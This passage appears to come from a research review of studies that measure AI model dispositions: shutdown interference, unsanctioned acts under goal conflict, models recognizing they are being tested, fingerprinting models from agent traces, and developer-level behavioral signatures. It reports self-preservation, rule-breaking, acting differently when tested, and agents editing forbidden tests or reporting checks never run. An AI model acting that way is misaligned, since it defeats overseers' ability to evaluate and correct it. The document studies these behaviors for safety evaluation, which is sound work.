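Suppose one model interferes with shutdown procedures much less often than others. It might have a weaker tendency toward self-preservation, or it might be reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. Järviniemi and colleagues use this example because the two explanations predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. The rate of interference alone can't distinguish them. A better test is to compare how often the model interferes when interfering would change the outcome and when it wouldn't.

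In an invented example, model A interferes in 40% of runs, whether or not interfering would keep it running. Model B interferes in 10% of runs when interfering would keep it running and 2% when it wouldn't. B looks less inclined to preserve itself because it interferes less often. But B's odds of interfering are more than five times as high when interfering would keep it running, while A's odds don't change.

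The same reasoning applies to scenarios that researchers designed to provoke misbehavior. If a model resists shutdown in one, it may have a tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found one of many prompts that could push it into almost any behavior. Removing the threat of shutdown and leaving the rest of the scenario unchanged helps to distinguish these explanations, provided that the researchers didn't tune the scenario with the threat in place.

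### How tuning can create a false effect

Järviniemi and colleagues had to tune their environments. They typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions, and some environments took about a dozen modifications before any appeared.

Tuning makes circular analysis possible. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) defines this as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Suppose any wording of a scenario has a 5% chance of triggering an unsanctioned act, for reasons unrelated to threats. A researcher writes a scenario that threatens the agent with deletion and rewrites it until the act appears, which takes 20 attempts on average. The researcher then removes the threat. If this changes the text enough to amount to a new wording, the act will disappear 95% of the time, and the threat will seem to have caused it.

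This is regression to the mean. The researcher picked an unusually effective text, so almost any change will make it less effective. Running the same text another thousand times wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it really does trigger the act.

To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on randomly drawn settings of the features, and also chose the model at random. They aimed for revisions that raised the average rate across all settings, so a revision that worked only when the agent was under threat was less likely to be kept.

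Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, prove that a similar method works for brain recordings. Researchers choose the time window in which the average over both conditions is highest, and then compare the conditions within it. Suppose the conditions have n₁ and n₂ recordings (N in total), averages m₁ and m₂, and independent noise with variance σ² in each recording. Then

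Cov(overall average, m₁ − m₂) = (n₁/N)(σ²/n₁) − (n₂/N)(σ²/n₂) = σ²/N − σ²/N = 0

A high overall average is therefore not evidence that either condition scored high by chance. This holds even when one condition has more recordings, as long as each recording has equal weight.

The proof doesn't fully cover the AISI experiment, because noise shrinks as the number of recordings grows, whereas a quirk of wording has the same effect however many runs the researchers collect. Since 75% of runs included a goal conflict, a revision that happened to work only with a conflict had three times the influence of one that worked only without it, which could exaggerate the effect of goal conflict. The researchers acknowledge the problem but consider it minor. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend choosing on one set of data and testing on another. Here, that would mean measuring the effects in environments that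 nobody had tuned, which would be difficult if those environments produced no unsanctioned behavior.

### Goals matter more than whether the act works

To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much each improved the regression's predictions. Let S be the improvement in log-likelihood from adding the six strategic features to a regression with only intercepts, N the improvement from adding the six others, and T the improvement from adding all twelve. The strategic share is

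(S − N + T) / 2T

For example, if S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the share is 110/200, or 55%. The strategic features contribute 60 when added first and 50 (100 − 50) when added last, and the share is the average of these two contributions divided by the total. Liu's Shapley values for agent components use the same principle.

The share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It covers only the variation that these twelve features explain, so it does not mean that half of the unsanctioned acts were strategic. UK AISI also notes that choosing different features might have produced a different split. In a few pairings, the researchers estimated the most variation that any regression could have predicted. A version of the regression with extra details of each environment captured about half of that amount on average, and the twelve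 features alone often captured much less.

The results for individual features are more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a regression to each of the 253 pairings separately. Where goal instructions or goal conflict had a clear effect, it was the expected increase in unsanctioned behavior in 92% of cases. If the directions were random, this would be about 50%. The cases aren't independent, since the 11 environments are variations on six basic scenarios and many of the models are related. Still, consistency this high is good evidence that many models share this tendency.

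The effects are modest, with an odds ratio of roughly 1.5, and some have a benign explanation. In the graphics processor environment, the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user to confirm first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. This environment also accounts for much of the apparent tendency of more capable models to be more sensitive to goal conflict. When the researchers excluded it and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, though the directions of the effects stayed about as consistent.

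Whether the unsanctioned act would work made little difference to how often the models chose it. This is some evidence against the view that they choose such acts mainly for their consequences, because an agent that did so should rarely choose an act that can't succeed. But the models may not have noticed that an act would fail. A goal conflict often took up several paragraphs, while the sign that an act would fail could be a calendar entry showing that two people would meet later that day anyway. Hopman and colleagues found a much larger effect when they reduced the agent's influence on the outcome, but they tested this on one model with one provocative prompt. The disagreement could therefore come from the model, the prompt or how clearly each study signaled whether the act would affect the outcome.

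Plain instructions had some of the largest effects. Models committed fewer unsanctioned acts when the prompt told them to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, or to consult people when uncertain. That matches the shutdown tests, where a sentence or two could remove most of the resistance.

### Filler text and model families

The effect of filler differed between developers. In some environments the filler also gave the agent more to do, for example by raising the number of false security alarms from 2 to 6 or the number of emails to sort from 8 to 16.

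The last two columns of this table come from the published counts. In the security review environment, the agent should point out an incorrect automated decision. The last column leaves out an environment in which the amount of filler never varied.

| Developer | Models | Effect of more filler on unsanctioned behavior | Pairings with no unsanctioned acts | Share of unsanctioned acts from the security review |
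|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Increase | 18 of 88 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 9 | Mixed | 52 of 99 | 78% |
| Google | 3 | Close to zero | 0 of 33 | 7% |
| Meta | 3 | Decrease | 4 of 33 | 7% |

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the effect of irrelevant filler varies more by model family than by capability. If so, Anthropic's models would have a conditional disposition to break the rules more often when there is more filler, and Meta's would have one to break them less often. Averaging the effect over all 23 models could hide both dispositions.

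However, the evidence for a family pattern is limited. The study's preregistered questions were about capability, not families. For a claim about families, the sample size is the number of models, not the number of runs. Three models would all move in the same direction a quarter of the time if each direction were random. Two of Google's three models are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model families also committed their unsanctioned acts in different environments. A pairing with no unsanctioned acts provides almost no evidence about the effect of filler, so the results for OpenAI's models depend heavily on the security review, while those for Meta's come mostly from other environments. An apparent difference between developers could therefore partly be a difference between environments. The transcripts are public, so other researchers could check this by comparing the families within each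 environment.

A separate experiment shows that extra text can make one model refuse more and another refuse less. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful requests. With random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. Grok also stopped completing harmless tasks at that length, so its fewer refusals may just mean that it was no longer working properly. The padding was far longer than AISI's filler, and the study tested only four models, so it doesn't confirm the family pattern.

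### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it classifies the situation as a likely test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest.

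These scores are also confounded, because a model can seem better or worse at recognizing tests depending on which model produced the transcripts it reads. In a crossed experiment, six models rated transcripts of real work that the same six models had produced. The model that produced a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings, and all six models rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use.

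The AISI researchers instead measured how often a model raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the runs they scanned, and in 69% of those in one environment. They often had no access to the full reasoning of models from other developers. Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so these rates are lower bounds on how often models recognize one.

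A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. It might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In one AISI transcript, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized the scenario as a test of self-preservation and refused to take part. It therefore never passed on a report of a security incident, and the judge counted the run as unsanctioned.

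Setting the features at random doesn't solve this problem, because the features themselves affect awareness. In the Claude 4.5 models, a goal conflict multiplied the odds that the model would mention a test by up to about two. Suspicion could therefore explain some of the effect of goal conflict on behavior. The researchers considered estimating how awareness changes behavior, but their data provided no strong evidence either way.

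*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out, however, that some suspicion comes from the task itself. If a high-stakes task would also make a model suspicious in real use, its behavior in the test may still be representative. This argument holds only if real tasks resemble the test tasks, and it doesn't apply to clues that appear only in tests, such as implausible emails.

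A more direct check is to change the model's internal activity so that it behaves less as if it were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which this made a model behave more as it does in deployment. Researchers could add this as a thirteenth randomized feature, but only for models whose internals they can access.

### From explaining behavior to predicting it

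Järviniemi and colleagues are more confident about effects within one model than about differences between models. They say their findings on these differences "should not be viewed as conclusive", because the models differ in capability, training, how often they misbehave and how aware they are of their situation. Overall, 21% of runs were unsanctioned, but this does not estimate how often these models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers tuned the environments and ran more tests where they expected to learn more.

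Tuning isn't always necessary to find effects of this kind. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li and Acquisti (2026) studied agents trading by email in a simulated market and did not try to provoke misconduct. Their classifier labeled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after a misaligned email from the other side, and 1.58 times as high when stock was low. These effects are about the size of AISI's for goal conflict, but they are patterns that arose during trading, when other circumstances may have changed at the same time.

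*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the AISI team, distinguishes showing that safety training can fail, as the blackmail study did, from explaining why it fails. Explaining why requires a theory of how the model makes decisions, which the post says the AISI experiment doesn't yet provide. The post proposes judging such theories by how well they predict behavior in environments not used to develop them.

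The filler pattern would be an easy one to test first. A researcher could record a prediction that more filler will increase unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's newer models and reduce it in Meta's, then test both families in the same new environments.

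## Recognising a model from its actions

If models have stable habits of their own, someone who watches an agent work should be able to tell which model is running it. Several research groups tested this in 2026 and often identified the right model out of a dozen or more. This is the strongest evidence so far that models differ consistently in what they do, although most of it comes from comparisons within a single scaffold.

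### Six small coding tasks

A company that buys access to a model through an outside service can't see which model answers, so a dishonest service could substitute a cheaper one. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method for detecting such substitutions. An auditor gives the agent three small coding tasks, each in two versions that differ in one condition.

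| Pair | Task in both versions | Change in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Fix a function that mishandles text made up only of spaces | The prompt also tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
| Recover | Run the tests, then fix a function that detects even numbers | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Resolve | Make a function convert usernames to lowercase, without modifying the tests | One of the tests wrongly requires capitals to stay |

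In one round of the first task, where the prompt doesn't mention tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file before replying, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests.

LIDAR converts one run of each of the six versions into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe behavior in a particular version, such as whether the agent looked for the cause of the temporary error before retrying. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six runs, for example of how often the agent repeats a command. LIDAR excludes response times and any mention of the model's name. However, 58 of the numbers describe the agent's messages, such as whether it announces a plan to run tests, so the method doesn't rely on actions alone.

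Each model first completes the whole set 15 times to provide reference samples. LIDAR then gives every model a score for how well its references match a new sample:

score = ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−dᵢ²/2t)]

Here n is the number of reference samples, dᵢ is the distance from the new sample to the i-th reference, and t controls how quickly the score falls with distance. Features that vary a lot between runs of the same model count less towards the distance. LIDAR first moves each reference three quarters of the way towards its model's average, so that unusual runs have less influence. It then picks the model with the highest score.

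Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. Random guessing would identify the correct model 4.2% of the time.

| Scaffold | Correct, all 24 models registered | Registered models named and accepted | Unregistered models accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 75.8% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 70.8% | 11.7% | 79.6% |
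| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 73.0% | 12.3% | 80.3% |

For the last three columns, the researchers registered only 16 models and included samples from four unregistered ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of samples from registered models that LIDAR identifies correctly and the share from unregistered models that it rejects. The figures for unregistered models are uncertain, because 15% is nine of 60 samples and all nine could come from one model. The mini-swe-agent test was probably smaller than planned, since no whole number of correct answers out of the planned 360 gives 96.30%.

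The results show that models differ consistently within a scaffold, but not that a model's signature survives a change of scaffold, because the researchers collected separate references in every scaffold. They chose the features and settings using OpenCode and OpenHands and then applied them unchanged in mini-swe-agent, so the method works in a new scaffold. But they never tested whether a model's references from OpenCode would identify it in mini-swe-agent. The references and the test samples also come from the same six task versions.

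Habits seem to carry over to new tasks when researchers average over many runs. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 coding runs. They divided the code repositories into two halves and summarized each configuration's runs in each half with eight numbers, such as the share of actions spent reading files. They then matched each summary from one half to the most similar summary from the other. With 111 configurations to choose from, the match was correct 85% of the time. Some configurations had worked on different tasks from others, which may have made matching easier. Some matches may also be due to the scaffold rather than the model.

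### Measuring the distance between two agents' habits

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, measured how much the habits of ten coding agents differ. A program called ProcGrep translates each run into standard actions such as "search", "edit" and "run test", and groups common sequences into longer procedures. A classifier that used these patterns named the right agent in 85.7% of new runs. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when all the new runs were on unfamiliar tasks. Oderinwale gives the accuracy of random guessing as 11.1%, which corresponds to nine agents rather than the ten studied.

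To compare two agents, Oderinwale uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of each action in the two agents' runs, then

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H is the entropy, −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), which measures in bits how unpredictable the next action v is. Suppose one agent spends 75% of its actions editing and 25% testing, and another does the reverse. Each has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Pooling their actions equally gives 50% editing and 50% testing, with an entropy of 1 bit. The divergence is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits, which is how much a single action reveals, on average, about which agent took it. The divergence ranges from 0 for agents with identical action frequencies to 1 for agents that share no actions.

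| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Student model and its teacher | 0.250 |
| Models from one family, different generations | 0.518 |
| Same model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

The student is SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained further on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These two models were the most similar pair of agents in the study. For example, both unusually often run a test immediately after creating a file. Training on runs by another company's model can therefore pass on that model's habits. But both agents worked in SWE-agent, and the resemblance may be weaker in other scaffolds. *DCAS* (2026) reports that every fine-tuned model in its experiments did worse in at least one scaffold outside its training.

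Moving Claude 3.5 from one scaffold to another changed its actions about as much as replacing a model with one from another generation of the same family. This is only one comparison, and it is an extreme one because one of the scaffolds, Agentless, follows a fixed routine that averages 13 steps. A scaffold that leaves more decisions to the model might change the model's behavior less.

Differences between scaffolds may also have contributed to the 85.7% accuracy. Three agents each used a scaffold that no other agent used (DeepSeek-R1 in DARS, DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless and Claude 3.5 in Agentless), so the classifier could have identified them from the scaffold alone. If it was always right about those three, and the count of nine agents leaves out the student, its accuracy on the other six would be about 78%. Those six all ran in SWE-agent, and guessing among them would be right 17% of the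 time. That is still good evidence of differences between models, but the models are old, ranging from GPT-4 to Claude 4.

Some of these differences may reflect how actions were labeled rather than the models' habits. According to ProcGrep, Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent ran a test within five steps of an edit in 90% of runs, while Claude 4 did so in 0%. Claude 4 solved more than twice as many tasks, so it is unlikely that it never tested its edits. More likely, it ran tests through commands that ProcGrep labeled as something else. If so, the labels would still help a classifier recognize Claude 4, but they wouldn't be evidence that it is careless.

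### A signature in a second scaffold

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) includes the test that LIDAR lacks. The study recorded the clicks, scrolling, keypresses and pauses of 14 models browsing Wikipedia and Amazon. Six of the models ran in two scaffolds: Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots, and Browser Use, which also supplies the page's HTML text. The table gives the F1 score averaged over these six models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's runs and rarely mislabels other models' runs as that model's. Guessing would score about 0.17.

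| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Browser Use | Browser Use | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Midscene.js | Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Browser Use | Midscene.js | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Both | Midscene.js | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Both | Browser Use | 0.78 | 0.74 |

A classifier trained on one scaffold was useless on the other. Training on both restored most of the accuracy, but the classifier could have learned a separate signature of each model for each scaffold rather than one common to both.

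Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the signature reflects an interaction between model and scaffold. But a classifier could also fail on a new scaffold if that scaffold shifted every model's behaviour by the same amount. The pauses between actions were the most useful features for identifying the model. Suppose model A pauses for 4 seconds and model B for 6 seconds in Midscene.js, and Browser Use adds 5 seconds to both. A classifier that has learned to label anything slower than 5 seconds as B will label both models as B, although A is still 2 seconds faster. Subtracting each scaffold's average from every feature before training would remove this problem. The researchers report no such adjustment, so it is unclear how much of the signature disappeared and how much only shifted.

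Some habits depend on the scaffold. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 repeatedly called OpenHands' editing tool without the required arguments, which ended several runs. It avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

Other habits persist when the scaffold changes. Badertdinov and Golubev ran some models in both a general scaffold similar to SWE-agent and the model developer's own scaffold (Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.5).

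| Model and habit | General scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, share of test commands that ask for short output | 96% | 98% |
| Opus 4.8, share of file reads that use the shell command sed -n | 61% | 3% |
| Opus 4.7, share of edits made with a Python script | 5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, share of edits made with a Python script | 69% | 55% |

In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 still asked for short test output but almost stopped using `sed -n`, probably because Claude Code has its own tool for reading files. GPT-5.5's preference for editing through Python scripts looks like a trait of the model, since the preference is strong in both scaffolds and Opus 4.7 rarely edits this way. However, the two models were compared directly only in the general scaffold.

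### Habits that identify a model and habits that matter

A model can be easy to recognize without having any disposition a user would care about. Claude Opus 4.6 specified short output in 23% of its test commands, and Opus 5 did so in almost all of them. This difference would help a classifier tell the models apart, but it's a poor reason to choose one over the other.

Differences in ability also don't fully explain models' recognisable habits. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of configurations that had the same scaffold and solve rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 pairs, the two configurations differed clearly on at least three of six measures, such as how often they ran tests. When one configuration's runs were split randomly in half, the halves differed by this amount in less than 1% of cases. In the browsing study, the correlation between a model's accuracy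 and how easy it was to recognise was only 0.14. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model specialised in operating screens, was among the easiest to recognise but answered only 3% of the questions correctly.

High identification accuracy can come from tiny differences. Suppose one agent spends 55% of its actions reading and 45% editing, and another does the reverse. Their divergence is only 0.007, but after 300 independent actions an observer could tell them apart about 96% of the time. Conversely, an important difference can be almost useless for identification if it rarely appears. If one model deletes a user's files in one run out of 1,000 and another never does, 999 of those 1,000 runs contain no sign of the difference.

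LIDAR records some important behavior, such as whether an agent changes the tests when the prompt forbids it. Leaving out the Resolve pair, which includes this behavior, reduced accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for Verify and 3.5 for Recover. But those runs also show the agents' other habits, so the drop may not come only from that behavior. For a typical correct identification, the most informative group of related features supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. An accuracy above 90% is therefore weak evidence that models differ in any particular way, including how well they follow instructions.

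### Predicting behavior in an unseen scaffold

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's answers outside a scaffold show how it will behave as an agent. It argues that this assumption is strong and unsupported, because a scaffold changes the model's inputs, outputs and interactions, and possibly its internal processing. The same doubt applies to predicting a model's behaviour in one scaffold from its behaviour in another. A stable disposition should help to predict what the model does in scaffolds other than those used to discover it.

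To test this, researchers could choose a behavior that matters, such as how often an agent checks its work after the last edit. They would run the same models in several scaffolds, set one scaffold aside, and use the rest to measure how much each model usually differs from the others. The prediction for the remaining scaffold is

predicted rate = other models' average in that scaffold + this model's usual difference from them

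The baseline prediction is the other models' average in the same scaffold, which uses information about the scaffold but none about the model. The full prediction adds the model's usual difference from that average. Suppose a model checks its work in 80% and 60% of runs in two scaffolds where the others average 60% and 40%, so its usual difference is +20 points. If the others average 30% in a third scaffold, the baseline prediction is 30% and the full prediction is 50%. If the model then checks its work in 47% of runs, the baseline is off by 17 points and the full prediction by 3, so the habit carried over. If it does so in 32% of runs, the baseline is off by 2 points and the full prediction by 18, so the habit was probably specific to the first two scaffolds.

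Without the baseline, the test would be too easy to pass. A scaffold that forces every agent to run the tests before finishing makes every model's behavior predictable, and a researcher could mistake that predictability for knowledge of the models. The test also needs enough runs, because a rate near 50% measured over 50 runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Testing for a conditional disposition requires a more specific prediction than testing for an average difference. Based on Kimi K3's behavior, a researcher might predict that the model will leave out required arguments when one tool both writes and edits files, but not when the scaffold has separate tools for writing and editing. The researcher could then test this prediction on any scaffold that Li and colleagues didn't use.

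No published study appears to have run this test on agents' conduct. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out one agent at a time and predicts whether its runs will succeed, with 89% to 97% accuracy. But the method uses the early steps of those same runs and predicts only success.

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) calculated how probable each action in recorded customer-service runs was for 12 models in 12 variants of a scaffold. The variants combined components such as planning and written reasoning. For each model, the researchers added the separate effects of two components on these probabilities to predict their joint effect. The median cosine between predicted and actual effects was 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same direction. It was lower on simulated household tasks (0.63) and SWE-bench (0.81). The researchers had already measured every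 component with every model, however, so their results can't show what happens when a scaffold contains something new.

The LIDAR data would be enough for a first attempt, because the 272 features are defined the same way in all three scaffolds. A researcher could subtract each scaffold's average, train on OpenCode and OpenHands, and try to identify the models in mini-swe-agent. It would be more useful to predict how often each model changes the forbidden tests or reports a successful check that it never ran. With only three scaffolds, a good result could depend on how similar they are, so the next step would be to add scaffolds with very different tools.

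## When a difference can be attributed to the developer

If a model shows the same behavior in every scaffold, a researcher can attribute the behavior to that model, but not yet to its developer. To attribute it to the developer, the researcher has to find it in the developer's other models and show that other developers' models lack it. Even then, the evidence doesn't show which of the developer's decisions produced the behavior, or whether the developer intended it.

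### Why 20 models can amount to four observations

Any model can run in any scaffold, at least in principle, so an experimenter can cross the two. Nobody can run Claude Opus as Google would have made it. Models are nested within developers, and the score equation becomes

Y = μ + developer + model within developer + configuration within model + ε

In an invented example, four companies have five models each, and a tester runs every model in four configurations and records how often it breaks a rule. The variance is 100 between companies, 50 between models from the same company and 40 between configurations of the same model. With enough runs to ignore noise, the variance of a company's average is

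100 + 50/5 + 40/20 = 112

Two of the companies publish a code of conduct for their models and two don't. The tester wants to know whether models from the companies that publish one commit fewer violations. The difference in violation rate between the two pairs of companies has a standard error of √(112/2 + 112/2), or 10.6 percentage points. A tester who treated the 20 models as independent would get 5.7 points and be far too confident.

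| Design | True standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 companies, 5 models each | 10.6 points |
| 4 companies, 50 models each | 10.1 points |
| 20 companies, 1 model each | 5.7 points |

Testing ten times as many models from the same four companies hardly helps. There are only six ways to divide four companies into two pairs, so if the code made no difference, one pair would still have the two lowest averages a third of the time. With 20 independent models divided into two groups of ten, one group would have the ten lowest scores by chance only about once in 92,000 times.

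A narrower claim can be tested on more units. If the tester only wants to compare the five models company A sells today with the five B sells, uncertainty comes only from the configurations, and the standard error is 2.0 points. If the claim also covers future models A and B make in the same way, the units are the ten models, and the standard error is 4.9 points. Both figures assume that a company's models are independent draws, which is optimistic when they share data and training methods.

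### The cooperation study

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from economics, including auctions, bargaining and trust games. Ten of the games measure cooperation. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The prompt gave the options neutral labels such as J and F and stated the number of rounds. There was no system prompt.

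The models behaved similarly in the coordination games, where two players gain by making compatible choices, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls the developer's identity the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the table cited in support gives only averages for each developer and doesn't compare them with any other predictor.

In a rough check using the published rates, differences between developers' averages account for 40% of the variation among the 25 models. Randomly assigning the models to developers, with the same group sizes, would give 25% on average, and the difference is not statistically significant. The three developers with at least six models provide better evidence, with a share of 36% compared with 11% expected by chance, but this evidence comes mostly from four Anthropic models.

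Those four also played under different conditions from most of the others. The 16 cheaper models played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the nine stronger models played only fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. The table therefore separates the two groups.

| Cooperation rate (number of models) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper models, all opponents | 39–40% (2) | 2–50% (5) | 8–57% (4) |
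| Stronger models, fixed opponents only | 69–72% (4) | 23–54% (3) | 36–56% (2) |

In the stronger group, all four Anthropic models cooperated more than the other five. If the company made no difference, the chance of those four taking the top places would be 1 in 126. In the cheaper group, Anthropic's two entries are one model, Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning. Models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba cooperated more.

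Differences in how their opponents played may explain a good part of the cooperation gap between Haiku and Opus 4.6. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5.1% after a defection. Its opponents cooperated in about half of the preceding rounds, while Opus's did so in 72%. At these rates, Haiku would have cooperated about 14 percentage points more often if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, closing nearly half of the gap. This adjustment is probably too large, because many of the fixed strategies reward cooperation, so some of Opus's opponents cooperated because Opus did.

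The ranking of two companies' models can also reverse from one generation to the next. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%. Among their successors, GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%. A researcher who tested only the older pair would have called OpenAI's models cooperative and Google's selfish, the opposite of what the newer pair suggests. All four played under the same design, so the opponents' rules don't explain the reversal.

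### Whether a company's models reason alike

Affonso also asked whether models from the same developer explain their choices in similar words. The analysis converted 41,520 written explanations into lists of numbers based on word frequencies, averaged them for each model, and measured the distances between the averages.

The silhouette score compares two of these distances. Let a be a model's average distance from its own company's other models, and b its average distance from other companies' models. Then

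s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5, and the model resembles its developer's other models. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.5. A score of zero means that the model is no closer to its developer's other models than to those of other developers.

The overall score was 0.001. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while OpenAI's averaged −0.60. The distance between companies was 1.33 times the distance within them, but this ratio fell to 1.0 without Anthropic. Only one developer's models had a recognizable way of writing about the games. Three of the seven developers could not have shown a shared style because they had only one model each.

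OpenAI's score might be negative even if its models are no less alike than models picked at random. Affonso's main text describes a negative score as meaning that a company's models are closer to another company's cluster than to their own. If the calculation used the nearest of the six other companies, even models scattered at random would tend to score below zero.

Anthropic's signature could also simply reflect release timing, since models that a company releases close together may resemble each other more than models released years apart. Anthropic's six entries all come from two adjacent generations, 4.5 and 4.6, while OpenAI's range from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4. Despite their similar wording, the six Anthropic entries cooperated at rates from 39% to 72%.

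Affonso suggests that the signature comes from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models using written principles, but concedes that the cause can't be identified from the data. Because only one company is distinctive, anything else that sets Anthropic apart would fit the data equally well.

### Lab signatures and the models behind them

Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, looked for patterns by developer in 18 kinds of behavior. Eighteen models from six developers read short passages and filled in a blank from five options, which Bosnjakovic scored from 1 to 5. For 14 of the behaviors, one end of the scale represents a fault, such as flattery or overconfidence.

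Five of the developers appeared in every test. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest level of the fault on 13 of the 14 scales, and Meta had the highest on 10. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.527, whereas 14 unrelated rankings would average about 0.07. On three scales measuring opinions with no right answer, such as attitudes to existing institutions, W was 0.289. Three unrelated rankings would average 0.33, so these scales showed no sign of a consistent order.

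The agreement across the 14 scales is real, but the published p-value of six in a million overstates how strong it is as evidence about companies. The calculation treats the scales as independent, although largely the same models answered all of them, so one weak model can lower its company's rank on many scales.

Meta's results show how this happens. One scale measured false balance, which means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals. Meta had the worst average, yet its Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.34, better than any of the three Claude models (1.40 to 1.45). The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B worsened the average by scoring 2.23. Without that model, Meta would move from fifth to third on this scale and on emotional sycophancy, but would still be last on moral sycophancy.

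Bosnjakovic kept the small model in because businesses use such models for low-cost tasks. That is reasonable for a claim about the line-up a customer can buy, and Bosnjakovic explicitly doesn't extend the results to unseen models. But Anthropic's line-up includes a flagship, while Google's consists mostly of cheaper Flash models, a mismatch like the one between the price tiers in Emergence World. The models' age also matters. In four upgrades from one major version to the next, the newer model had less of the fault in 26 of 30 comparisons.

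Bosnjakovic reports that companies' averages varied about as much as models within a company, with ratios between the two standard deviations from 0.84 to 2.09. Equal variation may sound like evidence against a company effect, but in the nested model it is evidence for one. With about three models per company, chance alone would make the averages vary only 1/√3, or 0.58, times as much as the models do. Removing that part gives

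developer variance / model variance = ratio² − 1/3

A ratio of 0.84 implies that the developer accounts for about 27% of the variation among models, and a ratio of 2.09 implies about 80%. These figures are rough because they come from five or six companies, but they suggest that knowing the developer helps somewhat in predicting how an untested model will behave.

The study also bears on whether Anthropic's models resemble each other only because they are close in age. Its three Claude models range from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, and their scores differed by at most 0.22 on the four scales with published details. But most of those scores were between 1.3 and 1.6, close to the minimum of 1, which leaves little room for differences. Bosnjakovic advises treating the company's pattern as a starting guess and testing the specific configuration.

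### Inferring intentions from one model per company

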